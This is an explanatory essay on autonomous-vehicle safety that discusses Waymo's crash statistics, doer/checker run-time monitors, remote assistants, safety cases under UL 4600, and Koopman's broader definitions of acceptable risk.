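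The choice of comparison is much less likely to explain the whole difference. Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* gives Koopman's estimate that unimpaired drivers go about 200 million miles between deaths, roughly twice as far as he assumes for drivers in general. If unimpaired drivers also had half as many injury crashes per mile, Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 64%. Waymo also counts all crashes regardless of fault, as Koopman recommends in *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*.

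Koopman's strongest reply is about deaths, although he made a mistake in the arithmetic. When Waymo had driven about 100 million miles, he divided each death among the vehicles in the crash, which gave Waymo 0.47 deaths. He called this roughly comparable to 0.63 for human drivers, but 0.63 is the probability that human drivers would have at least one fatal crash over that distance. He assumed one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so the expected number is 1, and Waymo's count was less than half of that. He was still right that there were too few data, since human drivers would cover the same distance without a fatal crash 37% of the time.

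Waymo has driven much further since then, but says it needs more miles to judge deaths separately. Brookings puts the US rate in 2022 at 1.35 deaths per 100 million miles. If robotaxis were involved in half as many, we would expect about 6 deaths over 900 million miles, compared with 12 for human drivers. The difference becomes clear at 95% confidence at about that distance. This agrees with *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success*, a 2026 article that Koopman co-wrote, which says the answer is hundreds of millions of miles away. Any big change to the software along the way would weaken the result.

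A reader of Koopman's newsletter asked whether cars that are less safe in a few rare situations would be worth accepting if far fewer people died overall. Koopman replied that Waymo's claims are overstated, that the overall effect will take years to establish, and that society will meanwhile compare robotaxis with people one incident at a time. The crash evidence on injuries is stronger than he suggests. But crash counts leave out some of the behaviour that worries him, such as a robotaxi driving past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

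## Can run-time monitors and safety cases carry the argument instead?

If nobody can show that a learned driver is always right, engineers can try to build a car that stays safe when the driver is wrong. Koopman and Wagner recommended this in 2016, using a design that Koopman now calls a doer/checker pair. The doer is the complicated software that drives the car, which may include any amount of machine learning. The checker is a small conventional program that monitors the car and can override the doer. The hospital shuttle's speed limiter is a simple checker, because it intervenes at 24 km/h whether a person, ordinary code or a trained model commanded the higher speed.

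To design a checker for a whole car, engineers first write the safety requirements separately from the functional ones. For example, getting a passenger to the clinic on time is a functional requirement, while never driving too fast to stop for an obstacle ahead is a safety requirement. They then turn the safety requirements into a safety envelope, a set of explicit limits on what the car may do. In his 2018 slides, Koopman allows the envelope to leave out some safe states if that makes its boundary simpler to calculate. When the car crosses the boundary, the checker triggers a safety response such as braking. Engineers build the checker to a high integrity level, with all the reviews and trace links of the V model. The doer can have a low integrity level because the checker is "entirely responsible for safety".

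Many of the doer's failures then stop being dangerous. If the doer tries to accelerate towards a parked van, the checker brakes and the passenger arrives late. Engineers call this a loss of availability, meaning the service fails but nobody gets hurt. The design also helps with retraining, because the checker's code and the evidence for it stay the same when the doer changes.

### Forty-three metres

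Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and the checker and brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond and then slow it at 6 m/s². The car covers 10 m during the delay and 20² / (2 × 6), or about 33 m, while braking. It needs about 43 m to stop, so the envelope requires more than that much clear road at this speed. If the doer is still holding its speed with an obstacle 40 m ahead, the checker intervenes.

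For a stationary obstacle, 40 m is slightly too late. The car would have 30 m left after the delay and would hit the obstacle at about 6 m/s. To prevent the crash, the checker has to act before the gap shrinks to 43 m, so engineers would add a margin. They also have to assume a braking rate. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², the car needs 60 m. A checker that always assumes 60 m is simpler and works in both conditions, but on a dry road it will sometimes brake when the car still has room to spare.

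Suppose the obstacle is a person in a wheelchair, and the learned detector misses them. The nearest object in the checker's data might be a van 200 m away. The checker calculates correctly from that data and lets the doer continue. Koopman's slides match parts of a self-driving system to validation methods. Control software gets conventional validation and a doer/checker pair, and path planning gets a safety envelope. For the parts based on machine learning, the slide has three question marks in place of a method.

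Suppose, for illustration, that the doer gives a dangerous command once every 1,000 hours and the checker fails to stop one in 100,000 of them. If the checker's failures are independent of the doer's, a dangerous command gets through once in 100 million hours, which is about the highest rate that the strictest level of IEC 61508 allows. But if one dangerous command in ten results from an obstacle missing from the data that both programs use, the checker will miss all of those commands. A dangerous command then gets through about once every 10,000 hours, however well the engineers wrote the checker.

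### Giving the checker its own detector

An obvious remedy is to give the checker a separate, simpler detector, such as a conventional program that reports anything solid a laser scanner finds above the road, without trying to classify it. That should find the wheelchair. But in *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) call the limited performance of simple monitors a major bottleneck. They propose letting the monitor also use the learned model's outputs, which such designs normally forbid, and derive conditions under which this preserves the safety guarantee.

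A detector for solid objects also misses things that are hazardous because of what they are or what they signal. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a robotaxi that dragged emergency-scene tape down the street and another that drove through a construction zone into wet concrete. A program that checks for solid obstacles would probably have allowed both, because tape is flimsy and wet concrete is flat.

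End-to-end models make checking harder. A checker can limit the speed of any car, but it needs a list of nearby objects to check a planned path against them, and an end-to-end model may never produce that list. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) traces the industry's shift towards such models. Koopman told Yoshida, in *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*, that the approach is "dangerous for safety" and needs a middle layer that people can "wiretap".

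Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that passes learned signals between its parts but also produces explicit objects and road features, which the car uses for safety checks as it drives. A separate validation layer then verifies the path the model generates. This closely resembles a doer/checker pair, though Waymo gives no integrity level for the layer. The objects come from a learned part of the model, so unless the layer has another source of information, it can't detect that a path goes through a pedestrian the model has missed.

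### After the car stops

The shuttle can usually stop where it is, but a car that stops in a motorway lane may cause a crash. The car needs a fallback, such as pulling over, and enough working steering, power and sensing to carry it out after a failure. The fallback only has to work for a minute or so, which makes it easier to build than a second complete driver, but it still has to fit the situation. In October 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard, hit the pedestrian and stopped. It then lost track of the person and pulled over, dragging them underneath. It should have stayed still, although pulling over is often safer than blocking a lane.

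A robotaxi that stops can also do harm. San Francisco's emergency services reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department's count later reached 74. Koopman and Widen note that nobody has definitively shown that any of these cases injured someone, but a delayed fire engine increases the risk to whoever is waiting for it. They also mention a group of robotaxis stranded when a concert overloaded the mobile phone network. So the checker doesn't fully convert safety problems into availability problems, because a car out of service in the wrong place is a safety problem.

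### Asking a person for help

Companies deal with many of these situations through remote assistants, people who advise a car over a data link. In his 2026 essay on edge cases, Koopman argues that robotaxis are not currently viable without them, except within very tight operating limits. He sets four conditions for the arrangement to be safe:

- The car has to recognise that it needs help. This is hard because trained models tend to be over-confident about edge cases.
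- The assistant has to understand the scene, which may include earlier events. A person lying in the road may have tripped, or the car may have hit them.
- The assistant needs enough time, and enough control over the car, to solve the problem.
- The company has to keep the assistants' own mistakes rare, through training, qualification and monitoring. If an assistant wrongly tells a car that a traffic light is green, the car may have no way to discover the mistake.

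Koopman estimates that an assistant may need tens of seconds or longer to understand the situation. At 20 m/s, a car travels 600 m in 30 seconds, so an assistant can't help it avoid an obstacle 40 m ahead. The car has to reach a temporarily safe state by itself and then call the assistant, as *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success* recommends. This arrangement also fails when the detector misses a wheelchair user, because nothing triggers the call.

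Assistants also have to be available when many cars need help at once. The same article mentions robotaxis stranded across a city during a power cut, when there weren't enough people to help. Koopman expects cars to need human help for a decade or more. That is a forecast, but the companies' continued use of assistants supports his view that cars need this help now.

### A claim about pedestrians

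Checkers and assistants reduce how much the car depends on its detector, but someone still has to show that the detector is good enough. Koopman wants developers to do this in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The table below shows part of a made-up safety case for the hospital shuttle, which assumes that gentle braking stops it from 25 km/h in 12 m.

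| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The shuttle finds pedestrians on the campus early enough to stop | This follows if the three claims below are true | The evidence below |
| Finding a person 15 m away is early enough | The shuttle stops within 12 m | Brake tests, wet and dry, with a full load |
| The test images represent the people on the campus | Hospitals have many people using wheelchairs and crutches | A survey of the campus, compared with the images |
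| The detector finds these people, and for the right reasons | It should still work when the background, clothing or light changes | Detection rates for each group, varying one thing at a time |

A nurse who knows nothing about neural networks could read this and ask about patients in beds. The last row deals with tests that a car passes by luck. Koopman, Kane and Black point out that a car may avoid a pedestrian only because its planner happened to choose a clear path. They also imagine a model that uses shirt colour, which test designers wouldn't think to vary, to predict who will step into the road.

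If the shuttle has a checker, the safety case also needs an argument about the checker. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) offers a template for a learned sensor with a monitor that checks for signs of failure or unfamiliar conditions. The template is meant to justify deploying the sensor, or at least to show that the monitor improves safety.

Some of the claims will turn out to be false once the shuttle is in use. In *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, Koopman and Kane (2021) propose linking each indicator, a measured quantity with a threshold, to a particular claim. For the shuttle, an indicator could be the percentage of pedestrians found by the laser scanner that the camera misses, with a threshold of 1%. If the camera misses 3% in winter, when patients are wrapped in blankets, the claim about the detector is false even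 if the shuttle has hit nobody. The team then has to find out why and correct the safety case.

Other indicators work only across a fleet. If the safety case allows one incident of some kind per 100 million km, a fleet that exactly meets this target will still have two or more incidents in 26% of 100-million-km intervals, but four or more in only 2%. An indicator like the shuttle's gives a much earlier warning, but it doesn't count people whom both the camera and the scanner miss.

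### What UL 4600 asks for

UL 4600 sets out what an autonomous vehicle's safety case has to address. "We're standardizing the safety case," Koopman said in Mobility Engineering Tech's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. A developer can use any sensors and software but has to work through long lists of topics called prompt elements. In the UL (2023) edition, these cover the effects of inaccurate, incomplete or biased training data, and of similar faults in test data and simulations. The developer has to argue that the risk is acceptable despite each of these faults.

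A developer can exclude a condition from the car's operating limits, but then has to argue that the exclusion is safe. In one of the standard's examples, a car isn't meant to drive in snow, but it may snow unexpectedly during a trip. The developer argues in the safety case that the car can stop in its lane in snow, and gives evidence that snow is rare enough where the car operates for occasional stops to be acceptable.

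UL 4600 sets no pass mark for a detector and no acceptable level of risk. It also doesn't cover whether a remote operator can control or supervise a car safely. It requires the developer to identify what people contribute to safety, but doesn't specify how to make sure they do it well. If Koopman is right that robotaxis depend on remote assistants, a safety case needs evidence about those assistants that the standard does not describe in detail.

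Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) reports that the US has no federal performance standards for autonomous vehicles, so developers largely decide for themselves when a car is ready. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, published its safety case framework in August 2026 as it began charging passengers in Las Vegas. Outsiders can use the framework to examine how Zoox reached its decision, which is more useful than just being told the car is safe.

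### Poison, non-toxic, edible

A safety case needs a definition of "acceptably safe". ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. In his slides *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, Koopman (2025) asks whether the audience would rather eat something poisonous, non-toxic or edible. He argues that the absence of unreasonable risk is like "non-toxic", because it means only that a car isn't dangerous enough for a recall.

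According to Koopman and Widen, carmakers in practice assess hazards one at a time and call the car safe if no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk. But small risks add up. If a car had 500 hazards, each with a 10⁻⁸ chance per hour of causing serious harm, it would cause serious harm about once every 200,000 hours. UL 4600 strongly recommends adding up the risks, though ISO 26262 doesn't explicitly require it.

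A low average crash rate would solve that problem but not others. Koopman and Widen imagine robotaxis that halve road deaths while doubling the deaths of pedestrians. If 20 of every 100 people killed had been pedestrians, there would now be 50 deaths, 40 of them pedestrians. They also give a real example of uneven risk, in which 11 of the fire department's 74 incidents were in or near San Francisco's Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. The district's many emergency calls may explain some of this.

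Koopman (2025), in *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, an earlier talk to the same IFIP group, proposes broader definitions.

| ISO 26262 | Koopman's replacement |
|---|---|
| Harm is physical injury or damage to people | Loss is any adverse outcome, including damage to property or the environment and wider harm to society |
| Risk combines the probability and severity of harm | Risk combines the probability of a loss, or a pattern of losses, with how much the consequences matter to those affected |
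| Safety is the absence of unreasonable risk | A system is acceptable if a safety case shows that it meets all its safety constraints |

A safety constraint is a limit that the people affected place on risk or on some other aspect of the system. In *Beyond Net Risk for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman (2024) lists seven criteria. Robotaxis should be safer than human drivers, avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable groups, and never drive negligently. They should conform to industry safety standards and have no specific faults that would justify a recall. Companies should also address ethical and equity concerns and earn lasting trust. Koopman told Autonomous Vehicle International that a company should meet all its constraints before optimising anything else, whether safety or profit.

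A fleet must meet every constraint, so failing a single one could keep it off the road even if it would halve road deaths. That is easy to defend when the fault is quick to fix, such as software programmed to roll through stop signs. But if the fix takes years, people will die in the meantime in crashes the fleet would have prevented. Koopman's definitions don't settle how to choose when the constraints conflict, and UL 4600 leaves acceptable risk to law and policy.

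### Persuasive but wrong

A well-written safety case can also convince people of something false. In *Independence and Safety*, a draft section of his 2025 book, Koopman warns that technical experts can easily tell a story in which less expert reviewers find no fault. A board might know a lot about vehicle operations but too little about machine learning to question the evidence for a detector. Reviewers may also have reasons to approve a car, such as stock options that become worthless if its launch is late.

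Koopman's remedy is independent review by technically competent people who gain nothing from a particular answer. UL 4600 requires reviewers to disclose conflicts of interest and the basis for their competence, and bars them from having helped to develop the system. But the assessor can come from inside the company. Koopman explained in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021) that the independent assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while experts from the development team assess its technical content. This is a weakness because a complete and traceable safety case can still be wrong. Koopman's later draft adds that, for life-critical systems, an external body must accredit the assessor's independence.

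Safety performance indicators are better protection in one respect, because they can prove a claim false regardless of what the reviewers believed. They work only if the company measures the right things and acts on the results.

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily the difficult part of a safety case can end up in a single line. It covers vision-language-action (VLA) models, a newer type of driving model that takes camera images and written instructions and produces driving actions. A passenger might tell such a car to reverse when someone is standing behind it. The researchers extended a standard hazard analysis to cover both safe and dangerous instructions in nine situations, such as overtaking and reversing. They then wrote two reusable argument patterns, one for rejecting dangerous instructions and one for accepting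 safe ones, and applied them to SimLingo, a model that drives in a simulator.

The patterns identify a hazard that older safety cases didn't need to address. But the car can reject the instruction to reverse only if it has detected the person behind it. In the SimLingo case, correct processing of the camera's images is one of several goals, and Yu and colleagues leave inconsistent perception and uncertainty to future work. In their procedure, the analyst also looks for suitable evidence for each goal in the system's documents, but there is no explicit step to look for evidence against the goal.
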